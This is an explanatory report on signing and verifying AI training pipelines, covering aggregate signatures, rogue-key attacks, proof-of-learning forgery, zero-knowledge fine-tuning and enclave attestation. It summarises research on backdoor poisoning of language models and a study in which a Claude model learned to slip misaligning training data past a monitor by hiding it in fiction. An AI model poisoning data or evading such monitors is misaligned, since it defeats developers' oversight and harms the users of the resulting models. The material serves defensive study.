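Now suppose the Tuner was meant to run its tuning examples, 5d27, through a safety filter first and sign a separate statement with 5d27 as the input and the filtered set, 9b61, as the output. Instead, it skips the filter and tunes on 5d27.

The result is exactly the five statements in the table. Every input that should match an earlier output does, the last row links the statements correctly, and the signature verifies. A user who knows only the five keys has no reason to expect a sixth statement.

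If the policy lists filtering as a required stage between training and tuning, skipped filtering is immediately visible. If filtering is part of the tuning stage, the policy must contain the digest of the approved code and configuration. A run with the filter switched off might have the digest 9ee7, which looks suspicious only to someone who knows it should be 4b0c. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that in-toto checks software against such a policy.

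Users need to get the policy from somewhere other than the record, since anyone who drops a stage from the record could also drop it from an accompanying list. To help with this, the five parties could sign the run plan in order before starting, and each could include the plan's digest in its stage statement. Users could then compare the plan with the five statements of what was done. They would still have to decide whether a plan written by these parties is strict enough.

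The parties can also apply the policy themselves. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend automatic checks before training, because rejecting an unsuitable dataset at that stage costs far less than rejecting the finished model. A Trainer that refuses any dataset without a curation statement protects even users who never look at the policy.

### Training before approval

In the third case, the Curator finishes the dataset on Monday, but its lawyers don't approve it until Friday. The Trainer has access to the files and starts training on Tuesday. The Curator signs on Friday, and the Trainer signs when the run ends.

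The Trainer used the right data, so all the digests match, and the signatures are in the right order. A Trainer that had waited until Friday could have produced the same record, apart from the start time, which the Trainer fills in itself.

The pipeline could require a separate start statement that contains the Curator's signature, which didn't exist before Friday, and is timestamped by an outside service. This still doesn't prove that the Trainer waited, since it could start on Tuesday and register the statement the following week. However, a run that normally takes 30 days but appears to have taken 20 would be worth investigating. The Trainer could also use the Curator's signature, which it could not have known on Tuesday, to derive the random seed that shuffles its data. But only someone able to rerun part of the training could check that it had used this seed.

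### Merges and branches

A base model may use dozens of datasets, each with its own Collector and Curator, and several companies may tune the same checkpoint. When a developer quantises a model, converting its weights to lower-precision numbers to save memory, Chaudhuri and colleagues also treat the result as a new artefact that needs its own record.

Stage statements can handle pipelines that merge and branch if the last field may contain several digests. A Trainer that uses 20 datasets lists the digest of the final statement in each dataset's chain, and a developer who merges two models does the same for each model's chain. When a pipeline branches, the new chains begin with the same statements. Place numbers are less useful in such a network because the Curators of different datasets have no set order. This is a serious limitation for ordered multi-signatures, which assume that all signers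 form a single sequence.

The order of the 20 datasets in the Trainer's list need not matter. *Composable Attestation* (2026) proposes cryptographic accumulators for combining evidence about parts of an AI system. An accumulator condenses a set of items into one short value that does not depend on their order, so it would suit a set of datasets but not a sequence of stages.

Merging also changes which signature scheme needs the least storage. Anyone can multiply BLS aggregates together, so a model with 20 datasets can still have one signature. If two chains share a statement, its signature appears twice in the product, and someone who holds that signature separately can divide one copy out. Aggregates from the 2020 scheme can't be multiplied together because each is built on its own random element *A*, so each dataset's chain would need to keep its own signature.

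A pipeline with 20 datasets, two statements per dataset, and one statement each for training, tuning and release produces 43 statements. BLS combines their signatures into a single 48-byte signature, which takes 44 pairings to verify. The 2020 scheme needs 21 signatures totalling about 3,000 bytes, which take 63 pairings to verify, so here it loses its usual advantage of needing fewer pairings. Separate elliptic-curve signatures would take about 2,750 bytes.

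These differences matter less because checking signatures is fast. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that some production models involve dozens of contributing parties and that verification becomes a bottleneck. But 44 pairings take about 50 milliseconds at about 1.1 milliseconds each, the speed that a recent study of vehicle networks measured. Hashing the weights can take many seconds, and aggregation does not shorten that.

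### When the same party signs twice

Pipelines also contain loops. A Trainer might train a model, use it to filter more data and then train again, but the schemes of 2020 and 2025 forbid repeated keys. In the 2020 scheme, if the same key *V* signs the messages 5 and 9, it contributes *V*^14 to the verifier's product. It would contribute the same value for the messages 6 and 8, so the verifier cannot distinguish the two pairs.

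In Tezuka and Tanaka's ordered scheme, a signature may not establish the signing order if a key is used more than once. Suppose the Trainer signs first and fourth and the Curator signs second and third. Each party's positions add up to 5. If they swap positions, the sums are still 5, so the same signature verifies for both orders.

The simplest workaround is to use a separate key for each role, but each key needs its own registration and protection. Users must also know which keys belong to the same company, or they may mistake two signatures from one company for independent agreement between two companies.

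Separate keys become impractical when there are many repetitions. For long jobs on shared machines, Chaudhuri and colleagues advise signing every checkpoint so that an attacker can't make an interrupted job resume from a corrupted checkpoint. A run with 200 checkpoints would need 200 keys. The Trainer can instead sign the checkpoints with an ordinary signature scheme, put their digests in a hash tree and include the tree's root in a single stage statement.

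For a loop between companies, the parties can close one chain and begin another whose first statement contains the digest of the old chain's last statement. They can then reuse their keys, but each new chain adds a signature. The user has to verify every chain separately, because the digest identifies the earlier chain but doesn't prove that its signature is valid. BLS aggregates don't need these workarounds, because only the messages have to differ, and the place numbers ensure that they do.

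### What each signer has to see

Before signing, a party should check the aggregate so far, its predecessor's statement and the files it receives. The Trainer needs the curated dataset but not the raw one. The Publisher needs the tuned weights but none of the data.

The earlier statements may be confidential, for example because they identify data suppliers or describe filtering methods. If each party signs the digest of its statement instead of the statement itself, later signers can verify the aggregate from the public keys and digests alone. But they can't check whether the hidden statements are consistent with each other, or whether a required stage is missing. An auditor bound to secrecy could inspect the statements and add a signed statement about them. The public keys must still be visible, so anyone who can link a supplier's key to a company can identify the supplier.

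Hash trees let a party reveal part of a record. The Trainer could make the six groups of information in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* the leaves of a small tree and use its root as the code and configuration digest. It could then show a security auditor the software environment, and three digests linking it to the root, without revealing how it sampled the data. The Curator could prove to a publisher that a particular article is in the dataset without handing over the rest. Chaudhuri and colleagues had not decided by 2024 how much detail to record. The options ranged from a dataset's address to a structure covering every record, which would show whether a specific example had been used in training.

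A digest doesn't hide information that is easy to guess. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes hashing the type of accelerator chip and the random seeds. But there are few types of accelerator, so an outsider could hash all their names and see which digest matches. The Trainer can prevent this by adding a long random value to each item before hashing it, and disclosing that value only to people who may see the item. The same applies to datasets, because a proof for one article contains the digest of its neighbour, and the recipient could test whether that digest matches a known text.

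### A signed pipeline for traffic sounds

*Poisoned Acoustics* is one of the few studies that demonstrate an attack on training data and then design a signed pipeline in response. It uses about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. A small neural network learns to sort them into six classes, from bicycles to trams. About 84% of the recordings are of cars and fewer than 3% are of trucks.

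The attacker relabeled 48 truck recordings as cars, or 0.5% of the dataset. Over three training runs, the network classified an average of 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Misclassifying every example of a class lowers overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the data, so a developer who monitors only overall accuracy may miss an attack on a rare class. However, the 0.5% figure makes the attack look smaller than it was, because the training set had only about 182 trucks and the attacker relabeled more than a quarter of them. The study also tested only one small network.

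In the proposed defence, a hash tree covers the dataset and each pipeline stage signs its output. The signatures use ML-DSA-65, a standard intended to resist quantum computers, and the design doesn't aggregate them. The root of the tree can go into an append-only log. In a test with a poisoned list of labels, the program reported that the root didn't match and aborted.

This test shows that the hash tree detects labels changed after its root is fixed. The study reports no test of the chain of signatures. The design builds the tree only after feature generation, but the study rates the earlier label files as highly exposed to this attack. If someone changes those files before the tree exists, the tree commits to the wrong labels, and only a signature on the label files themselves would reveal the change. If the labelling company flips the labels before signing, that signature is still valid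 and doesn't reveal the change.

### Aggregate signatures in machine learning so far

Very little published work applies aggregate signatures to training provenance, and none of the systems below uses them to record the order of training stages. The closest is *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025), which aims to prove that a language model comes from an approved dataset without revealing the data or the weights. An authority, such as a hospital, puts each dataset in a hash tree and uses BLS to sign the root together with a description. The model's provider then gives the user a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The paper mentions aggregation as a way to check datasets from several authorities at once, but in its protocol each dataset has its own signature.

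ZKPROV links data to weights less strongly than the paper suggests. The provider subtracts the base model's weights from the tuned ones and multiplies the difference by a vector, which is derived from the random values it used to hide the signature and the description. It then proves that it did this calculation correctly, but it could do the same with weights trained on any other data. The proof shows that the provider holds a signed description and a certain change in weights, but these steps don't show that the dataset caused the change.

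Most other applications are in federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and send only their model updates to a server that combines them. *VFL* (2020) describes earlier work that used pairing-based aggregate signatures to check the combined result. Every participant had to take part in verification, which became burdensome when there were many. *A Verifiable Federated Learning Scheme Based on Homomorphic Encryption and Group Signature* uses BLS-based group signatures for vehicles. A vehicle can sign anonymously as a member of the group, but the system can trace it if something goes wrong. The server does 42% and 34% less work than in two earlier schemes, but it still needs 3*n* + 1 pairings for *n* vehicles, which takes about a third of a second for 100 vehicles.

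*Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (2025) uses a related technique. Each device sends a signature-like tag with its update, and the server combines the tags into one that matches the combined update. The combined tag does more than an aggregate signature, because it lets users check the result of a calculation as well as who supplied its inputs. But the technique works for adding updates together, which is far simpler than a training run.

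Outside federated learning, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) uses BLS to combine the votes of several AI validators before an automated action goes ahead. The validators must prove that they hold their secret keys when they register. The verifier takes public keys only from the registry and ignores any that arrive with the proof. A training pipeline should follow the same rule for public keys.

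These systems combine contributions from participants who work in parallel, often in large numbers and over many rounds, so aggregation saves more in total than it does for a chain of five.

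## What can a valid chain not show about the data and the weights?

When every check on a release succeeds, the user knows that the holders of five keys signed the five stage statements, but not whether the statements are true. The verification equation uses only a hash of each statement, so it holds just as well for "we removed all personal data" as for the opposite.

A valid chain doesn't rule out harmful data that the parties signed in good faith, or sabotaged work that an employee signed with a valid key. Even if every digest in the Trainer's statement is genuine, the signature doesn't show that training on the stated input produced the stated output.

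### Honest signatures on harmful data

Poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the model behaves. The usual goal is a backdoor, with which the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the absolute number of poisoned documents matters instead.

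The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens (words or word fragments). A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured the perplexity of each model's output, roughly how unpredictable each token is, with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

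With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was a shrinking share of the data as the models grew:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share of tokens that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
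| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The pattern was the same in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These were simple backdoors in fairly small models. In a separate test, where a trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first phase of training survives realistic safety training. So 250 documents may not be enough for every attack. But a Collector that gathers billions of pages is unlikely to notice a few hundred bad ones. If they are in the raw dataset when the Collector hashes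 it, the root commits to them, and the later signatures protect them from removal.

The Curator's filter removes only what it detects. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They had a Claude model write training examples meant to misalign a small research model, so that it would behave in harmful ways its developers did not intend. The examples also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

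The researchers deliberately made this contest one-sided, and such monitors are only one of Anthropic's defences. The experiment therefore shows that harmful data can pass screening, but not how often this happens in practice. Training data can also cause misalignment without looking harmful. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one subject causes misaligned behaviour on others, and notes that researchers have induced it with harmless or unrelated data.

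In the five-party pipeline, the Tuner could run the approved filter, get a clean result and sign a statement saying so. The chain would be valid and every statement in it true, but the tuned model could still be misaligned. The Tuner can make it harder to get harmful data past the filter by keeping the filter secret, so that attackers can't practise against it. Users can still check the digest of the filter's code against their policy, but they would need an auditor to assess whether the filter is effective.

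The chain becomes useful once someone discovers the problem. If researchers identify the 250 documents a year later, hash trees can show which signed datasets contained them, and people can follow the linked statements from those datasets to the affected checkpoints and releases. The makers of models based on LAION-5B had no such record. A Curator that kept its data can also rescan it with a better monitor, and the signed root shows that the data is unchanged.

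### Data that change after collection

Recorded digests help against the expired-domain attack on datasets that list web addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that an attacker could buy enough expired domains to control a modest fraction of the images in a popular dataset. They found no sign that anyone was exploiting this at the time.

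If the Collector records a digest for each image, the Trainer can hash its own downloads and discard any that don't match. However, websites also resize and recompress images for innocent reasons, and these changes cause a mismatch just as an attack would. A Trainer that discards every mismatch would therefore lose some good images too.

The digest also protects only what the Collector downloaded. If the attacker bought the domain before the Collector's first download, the digest matches the attacker's image. The same problem affects pages that anyone can edit. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open training dataset. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the edits are in place when the Collector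 copies Wikipedia, every later check will confirm that the poisoned copy is unchanged.

### Insiders with a valid key

The security definitions for signatures don't address threats from insiders, such as the intern whom ByteDance reportedly fired in 2024 for interfering with a training process. They cover only attackers who lack the honest signer's key, so if an employee sabotages a run and then signs the result with the employer's key, the signature is not a forgery.

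Whether the record exposes such sabotage depends on what the insider changes. If an insider at the Trainer edits the training script, the digest of the code changes from 63b8 to something else. A user who knows the approved digest will notice if a system outside the insider's control computed the new one. But the insider might feed extra data into the running job or alter the weights in memory. The script's digest then stays the same, and the output digest 08bf correctly identifies the sabotaged checkpoint. Nobody knows what digest a run without the sabotage would have produced, so users have nothing to compare it with. An insider who writes the stage statement can also enter whatever digests users expect.

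The signature still prevents the Trainer from later denying that its key signed this checkpoint. But a company key doesn't identify the employee responsible. The Trainer could instead give its staff separate keys and require two people to approve every stage statement. An ordered multi-signature suits this case better than the whole pipeline, because both people sign the same message, the engineer first and the reviewer second. The second signature adds little if the reviewer reads only the statement. To detect sabotage, the reviewer needs logs that the engineer could not edit, or a way to check the run itself.

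### Did these data produce these weights?

The Trainer's statement gives digests of the input, the code and the output. Users want to know that running this code on this input alone produced this output. The signature covers the digests only as text, so the Trainer could train on any data and still enter a95d, the Curator's digest, as the input.

The developer could also train on the curated dataset plus a small number of extra documents. Evidence from Souly and colleagues suggests that 250 might be enough for a backdoor, and no digest in the statement would reveal them.

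Membership inference tries to determine from a finished model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that research on the method's limits indicates it can neither reliably confirm nor refute this for large models. Better evidence has to come from the training run, and researchers have proposed three main ways to get it: replaying parts of the run, proving the calculation cryptographically, and training on hardware that reports what it did.

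### Replaying parts of the run

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof of learning, in which the Trainer keeps a transcript of the run. The transcript contains a checkpoint after every *k* training steps, the data used in each step and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. A verifier picks some of the intervals. For each one it loads the checkpoint *W*ᵢ at the start, repeats the *k* recorded steps and obtains weights *W*′. It accepts the interval if

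‖*W*′ − *W*ᵢ₊₁‖ ≤ δ,

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance δ allows for the rounding differences between honest runs, which stay small over a short interval.

The verifier needs access to the data and enough hardware to repeat the chosen steps. The Trainer needs storage for the checkpoints. For a model of 13 billion parameters at two bytes each, 1,000 checkpoints take up 26 terabytes. An exact replay also requires the optimiser's internal values, which increase the total to several times that.

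The tolerance makes fraud possible. Suppose the Trainer wants to pass off weights *V* that it trained on other data. It invents *N* intervals whose checkpoints are evenly spaced on a straight line from the starting weights *W*₀ to *V*, and it records a learning rate close to zero. When a verifier replays an interval, the weights hardly move from the first checkpoint, and the next checkpoint is only ‖*V* − *W*₀‖/*N* away. If *N* is large enough, this distance is below δ and every interval passes.

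A verifier could reject this transcript because of its absurd learning rate, but more careful forgeries exist. In *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang and colleagues developed some that took little compute and worked under different verification settings. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version of proof-of-learning without better understanding how optimisation works in deep learning.

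Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud responded in 2023 with proof of training data, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The Trainer commits to its random seed in advance, which limits its freedom to choose a convenient order for the data. The verifier also checks for overfitting, because models temporarily overfit to data they have just been trained on. If a checkpoint doesn't predict the batches reported as most recent unusually well, the Trainer probably did not use them. The combined tests caught all the attacks on proof of learning known at the time.

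However, the overfitting test works only on data the verifier has. It can expose a Trainer that left out a large part of the declared dataset, but it can't detect 250 undeclared documents.

Replaying a sample of intervals could also easily miss poisoned documents. Suppose a run trains on 260 billion tokens in 1,000 intervals, and an insider adds 50 poisoned documents to each of five intervals. A verifier who replays 20 intervals at random has about a 10% chance of picking at least one of the five. To raise that chance to 95%, the verifier would have to replay about 45% of the intervals. Even in a poisoned interval, the added documents make up only 0.03% of the tokens, so a replay without them might still end within the tolerance.

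Signatures can make a transcript harder to invent after the run. The Curator's signed root fixes the permitted data, and a signed run plan fixes the learning rate and the seed. If the Trainer signs each checkpoint's digest during the run and an outside service timestamps it, the Trainer can't select or rewrite checkpoints once it knows how the run ended. But this doesn't stop a Trainer that secretly prepared *V* beforehand and releases the false checkpoints on schedule.

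### Proving fine-tuning in zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the replay with a mathematical check that doesn't reveal the data. Akgül and colleagues designed such a proof for LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains two small matrices *A* and *B*, and the model uses *W* + *BA*. The shared inner dimension of *A* and *B*, called the rank, is often 8 or 16, so far fewer numbers change than in full training, which keeps the proof manageable.

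The protocol has five steps:

1. The Tuner publishes a digest of the starting weights, the root of a hash tree over its dataset, and a digest of the training programme. Each leaf of the tree covers an example and details such as its source and licence.
2. It draws batches of examples, either from a public seed that lets others recompute the selection or in secret. In both cases it proves that every example is in the tree.
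3. For each training step, it proves that it calculated the loss, the gradients and the new values of *A* and *B* as the programme requires.
4. It combines the proofs for all the steps into one.
5. The verifier checks this final proof against the three published values and the digest of the tuned weights.

Unlike a signature, the proof can show, within the limits of its approximations, that some sequence of permitted batches leads from the stated starting weights to the tuned ones under the stated programme. Unsigned data would make the proof fail, because every example must belong to the committed tree. The Tuner can also prove that it respected a quota, such as a cap on medical examples.

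On a server with four GPUs, proving one step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. One pass through the largest training set, 200,000 examples in batches of 64, takes 3,125 steps, or about 15 hours of proving at rank 8 if the steps run one after another. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in about 0.18 seconds. The proof system requires whole-number arithmetic and approximations of some functions, which raised the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%. The paper doesn't name its base model, so it is hard to tell how much computation the method would need for a current large one. Its authors consider full-parameter fine-tuning still too computationally demanding to prove routinely.

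The approximations may also weaken the guarantee. According to the paper, the proof accepts each updated number if it is within a tolerance of the correct value, and the default tolerance is at least 0.003. The optimiser, AdamW, typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step, and 0.0001 is a common learning rate for LoRA. If the check works as described, a dishonest Tuner could therefore move a weight about 30 times as far as an honest step would, in either direction. The paper reports that attempts to exploit the tolerance failed because the proof enforces the limit at every step. But small deviations within the limit could still add up over thousands of steps, as in the straight-line attack on proof of learning.

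The proof also doesn't show how the starting weights were made, who assembled the dataset, or whether its contents are harmless. If the base checkpoint contains a backdoor, the Tuner can still prove that the fine-tuning was done correctly.

A signature chain can supply the identities. The Trainer's signature covers the starting weights, the Curator's covers the dataset, and the Tuner can include a digest of the proof in its stage statement. The proof system uses special hash functions such as Poseidon, which take less computation to prove than SHA-256. To combine the chain with the proof, the Curator would therefore have to sign a second root for the same data, computed with one of these functions, and someone with access to the data would have to confirm that both roots were computed from it.

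ZKPROV ties a hospital's BLS signature on a dataset to a change in a model's weights. It saves computation by not proving the training steps, but its security proof doesn't rule out training on data other than the signed dataset. Namazi and colleagues define a successful attack on soundness as an accepted proof that contains a signature on a dataset description the authority never signed. Training on one dataset while using a genuine signature for another doesn't meet this definition.

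ZKPROV's proving time is also unclear. In one test, generating a proof took 0.84 seconds for a model with 8 layers and 1.45 seconds for one with 32. The same times appear in a test that instead varied the number of datasets from one to three. A comparison with other systems gives 122 seconds. Whichever figure is right, ZKPROV proves a weaker claim than a proof of the training itself would.

### Training inside attested hardware

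Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which isolates it from the rest of the machine and from the machine's operator. The processor measures the software that starts inside the enclave and signs a report of the result, called an attestation. A remote user can then check which code ran without repeating the calculation.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype that applies this to a model's life cycle using Intel TDX, which isolates entire virtual machines. Before a stage begins, the Atlas software hashes every input and has a verification service check the input's record. The stage then runs in the enclave while the software logs its settings and changes. At the end, a key generated inside the enclave signs a record of the inputs, outputs, code and environment.

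Each record also includes the digests of its inputs' records, and an append-only log stores every record. This is a chain of hash-linked ordinary signatures like the one described for the five parties, except that a measured program fills in the fields instead of an employee. A verifier checks the signatures and digests, then the hardware's evidence about the run, and then as much of the earlier history as its policy requires.

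Atlas added less than 8% to training time in preliminary tests of fine-tuning a BERT language model and a model for ranking search results. Most of the extra time went into generating the records. The paper also cites earlier work in which fine-tuning models such as Llama 2 inside enclaves added less than 10% overhead. These overheads are far lower than those of zero-knowledge proofs, and the training can use ordinary arithmetic.

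An enclave's signed record identifies the data a run used if the measured program hashes all the data it reads and has no other input, as long as the hardware is sound. An insider could not then add 250 documents without changing the recorded input or the measured code. Akgül and colleagues argue that enclaves alone cannot settle which data a run used, and they are right if the attestation covers only the program.

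The prototype doesn't yet provide this for large models, which are trained almost entirely on GPUs and across many machines. Spoczynski and colleagues protect data moving between the processor and the GPU, but leave attestation of the GPU itself and coordination of enclaves across machines to future work.

The hardware has to be trusted too. Atlas assumes that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities and excludes physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Yet its threat model includes malicious insiders at the company that runs the computers, the people best placed to attack the hardware physically. An insider who extracted an attestation key from a processor could sign reports for runs that never happened in an enclave. Atlas also assumes that the log and the verifiers are honest.

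Someone has to decide which code is acceptable, because a program can run exactly as measured and still be the wrong one. The parties' signatures on a run plan can record who approved the code. Signatures are also needed for work that doesn't run in an enclave, such as legal review or labelling by people. The Trainer's signature identifies the company that takes responsibility for the result, which the hardware's key can't do because it only identifies a machine.

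An enclave could also prevent the premature training that signatures alone did not expose, where the Trainer started on Tuesday but the Curator's lawyers did not approve the dataset until Friday. The measured program could be written to read the data only after it verifies the Curator's signature. That signature did not exist before Friday, so a valid attestation would show that the recorded run started after approval, regardless of the start time in the Trainer's statement.

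## Which keys must be trusted, and what if one is stolen?

A user who checks a chain needs the right five public keys, and only their owners must hold the matching secret keys. An attacker can forge signatures by stealing a secret key, or by registering a public key computed from somebody else's.

### Rogue keys

Suppose the five parties all use BLS to sign one document, such as a run plan or a release manifest. The Curator's public key is *pk* = *g*₂^*x*. An attacker picks a number *s* and registers the key

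*pk*′ = *g*₂^*s* / *pk*.

Since the message *m* is the same for everyone, the verifier can multiply the public keys together first. For these two signers the check becomes

*e*(σ, *g*₂) = *e*(*H*(*m*), *pk* · *pk*′) = *e*(*H*(*m*), *g*₂^*s*).

The Curator's key has cancelled out. The attacker can now compute σ = *H*(*m*)^*s* for any message *m*, and it passes as a joint signature by the Curator and the attacker. In the toy group of 11 elements, let the Curator's secret be 3 and let the attacker pick *s* = 5. The rogue key is *g*₂^5 / *g*₂^3 = *g*₂^2. If the message hashes to *g*₁^4, the forgery is *g*₁^20, which equals *g*₁^9 because exponents wrap around at 11. The verifier computes 4·(3 + 2) = 20, which also wraps around to 9, so the forgery passes.

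In a real group, the attacker doesn't know the secret key for *pk*′, which is *s* − *x*, because only the Curator knows *x*. The attacker can therefore forge a signature that appears to come from both of them, but can't sign under *pk*′ alone.

The trick carries over to the ordered scheme of 2007 if nobody vets the keys. With the Curator's key (*S*₁, *T*₁, *U*₁) in first place, the attacker picks *s*, *t* and *u* and registers

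*S*₂ = *g*^*s* / *S*₁, *T*₂ = *g*^*t* / (*T*₁*U*₁) and *U*₂ = *g*^*u*.

The verifier's two products are then *S*₁*S*₂ = *g*^*s* and *T*₁*U*₁ · *T*₂*U*₂^2 = *g*^(*t* + 2*u*), and the attacker knows both exponents. It picks *r* and publishes *R* = *g*^*r* and *Q* = *H*(*m*)^*s* · *R*^(*t* + 2*u*), and the verifier accepts them. A dishonest Publisher that registers last could cancel all four earlier keys in this way and sign for the whole pipeline.

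BLS is safe if the messages differ, because each key then stays in its own pairing with its own hash value. The 2020 scheme is not, because its verifier multiplies *V*₁^*m*₁ · *V*₂^*m*₂ together before computing a pairing. An attacker can fix both messages, pick *y* and *z*, and register

*V*₂ = (*P*^*z* / (*Q*^*y* · *V*₁^*m*₁))^(1/*m*₂).

The product is then *P*^*z* / *Q*^*y*, an ordinary public key whose secrets the attacker knows. The schemes of 2007, 2020 and 2025 need only three pairings because they multiply keys together in this way, so all three depend on careful key registration.

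### Proofs of possession

*BLS Signatures* (Boneh, Bradley and colleagues, July 2026), the current internet draft for BLS, offers three defences. The draft expires in January 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

- The verifier rejects an aggregate if any two messages in it are the same.
- Each signer puts its public key in front of its message before hashing, which makes the messages different.
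- Each public key comes with a proof of possession, which is a signature on the key itself.

A BLS chain of stage statements already meets the first condition, because each statement names a different place and a different key. Only the third defence lets the parties sign the same document, and verifying the aggregate signature then takes two pairings.

For the proof of possession, the Curator computes π = *H*′(*pk*)^*x*, where *H*′ is a second hash function used only for these proofs. The holder of the rogue key would need *H*′(*pk*′)^(*s* − *x*), which they can't compute without the Curator's *x*. The draft requires a valid proof for every public key. If a verifier skips verifying the proofs, the fast check for a common message doesn't protect against forged aggregates.

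The second hash function is important because without it an attacker could use the Curator's ordinary signatures to prove possession of a rogue key. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the owners of public keys, commonly ask an applicant to sign its own request with the new key. *The Power of Proofs-of-Possession* (Ristenpart and Yilek, 2007) shows that this check fails for BLS multi-signatures if applicants use the same hash function for these requests as for ordinary messages. The attacker gets the Curator to sign a message consisting of the bytes of *pk*′, which produces *H*(*pk*′)^*x*. Dividing *H*(*pk*′)^*s* by this signature gives the attacker a valid proof for the rogue key. The attack also works if the authority asks for a signature on a random challenge, because the attacker can pass the challenge to the Curator. A Curator that reads what it signs would refuse such a message,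 but an automated service that signs any file might not.

Ristenpart and Yilek proved the BLS multi-signature secure with separate hash functions, but their proof doesn't extend to the ordered schemes. Boldyreva et al. and Tezuka and Tanaka both use the certified-key model, in which the attacker must hand over the secret key for every public key it registers. A real registry shouldn't collect secret keys, but it can require a zero-knowledge proof that the applicant knows its secret key. This is a stronger requirement than showing that the applicant can produce one signature.

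Such a proof must cover every part of the key. Suppose the registry for the 2007 scheme checks only that each applicant knows its *s*. An attacker can pick *s*′, *t*′ and *u*′, compute the first and third parts of its key honestly, and register *T*′ = *g*^*t*′ / *U* as the second part, where *U* comes from the Curator's key. The attacker then takes a signature (*Q*, *R*) that the Curator made as the first signer and multiplies *Q* by *H*(*m*)^*s*′ · *R*^(*t*′ + *u*′). The result verifies with the attacker as first signer and the Curator as second, although the Curator never signed second.

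Pan and Wagner describe the plain public-key model as the widely accepted setting for multi-signatures. Signers in this model generate their keys independently and prove nothing about them. BLS fits this model if each message contains its signer's key, which is another reason to prefer it for a chain of stage statements.

### Mistakes in the software

Under the draft, verifiers also check that a public key is a valid element of the right group and isn't the identity element, 1. The identity is the public key for the secret key 0. With that key, the valid signature on every message is also the identity, so the key's owner could claim at any time to have signed a different message.

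Developers sometimes get these details wrong. Trail of Bits's *Anza BLS Signatures* (March 2026) reported six issues in a BLS library from the blockchain company Anza. The library didn't reject the identity as a public key, used incorrect tags for separating its hash functions, and didn't prevent rogue-key attacks during verification. Two months later, Least Authority's *BLS Signatures Crate Security Audit Report* (2026) listed as its first issue that the library's proof of possession did not necessarily protect against rogue keys.

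Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7R9KHDAS · cloudflare/circl* describes a critical flaw in Cloudflare's library that let an attacker forge signatures on any message without anyone's key. In one configuration, the library accepted the identity element as a signature, and processing it replaced the message's hash value with a fixed invalid point.

### Who would run the registry?

A registry for AI pipelines would have to establish that a key belongs to the company it names, check the accompanying proof, and record when the key became valid and when its owner withdrew it. Hugging Face could do this for the models it hosts, but intruders broke into part of its infrastructure in July 2026. If they had controlled the registry, they could have replaced the Publisher's key along with the weights. Certificate authorities already verify company names, but Ristenpart and Yilek found that the authorities rarely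 demanded proofs strong enough for the certified-key model.

Users can depend less on the operator by checking the proofs themselves, since anyone can verify a proof of possession from the public key alone. Zellic's audit finding *Lack of proof-of-possession verification* shows why they should. The Session Token contract let its owner add keys to a combined key without proofs, so the owner could have added a rogue key and then signed alone for the whole group.

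A proof of possession doesn't show whether the "Curator" in the registry is the real Curator. If the registry is a transparency log, a public append-only record, companies can watch it for keys that others registered in their name. They would detect an impostor only after the false key appeared, so a careful user might wait a few days before trusting a new key.

### Secrets left over from setup

The 2007 scheme needs almost no setup. All parties use the same groups, generator and hash function, none of which is computed from a secret. The 2025 scheme of Tezuka and Tanaka needs public constants that somebody computes from three secret numbers, *d*, *x*₁ and *x*₂. (The earlier description of the 2020 scheme called *x*₁ and *x*₂ *s* and *t*.) These constants include *X* = *g*₁^*x*₁ and *Y* = *g*₁^*x*₂. The security proof assumes that no attacker knows the secret numbers.

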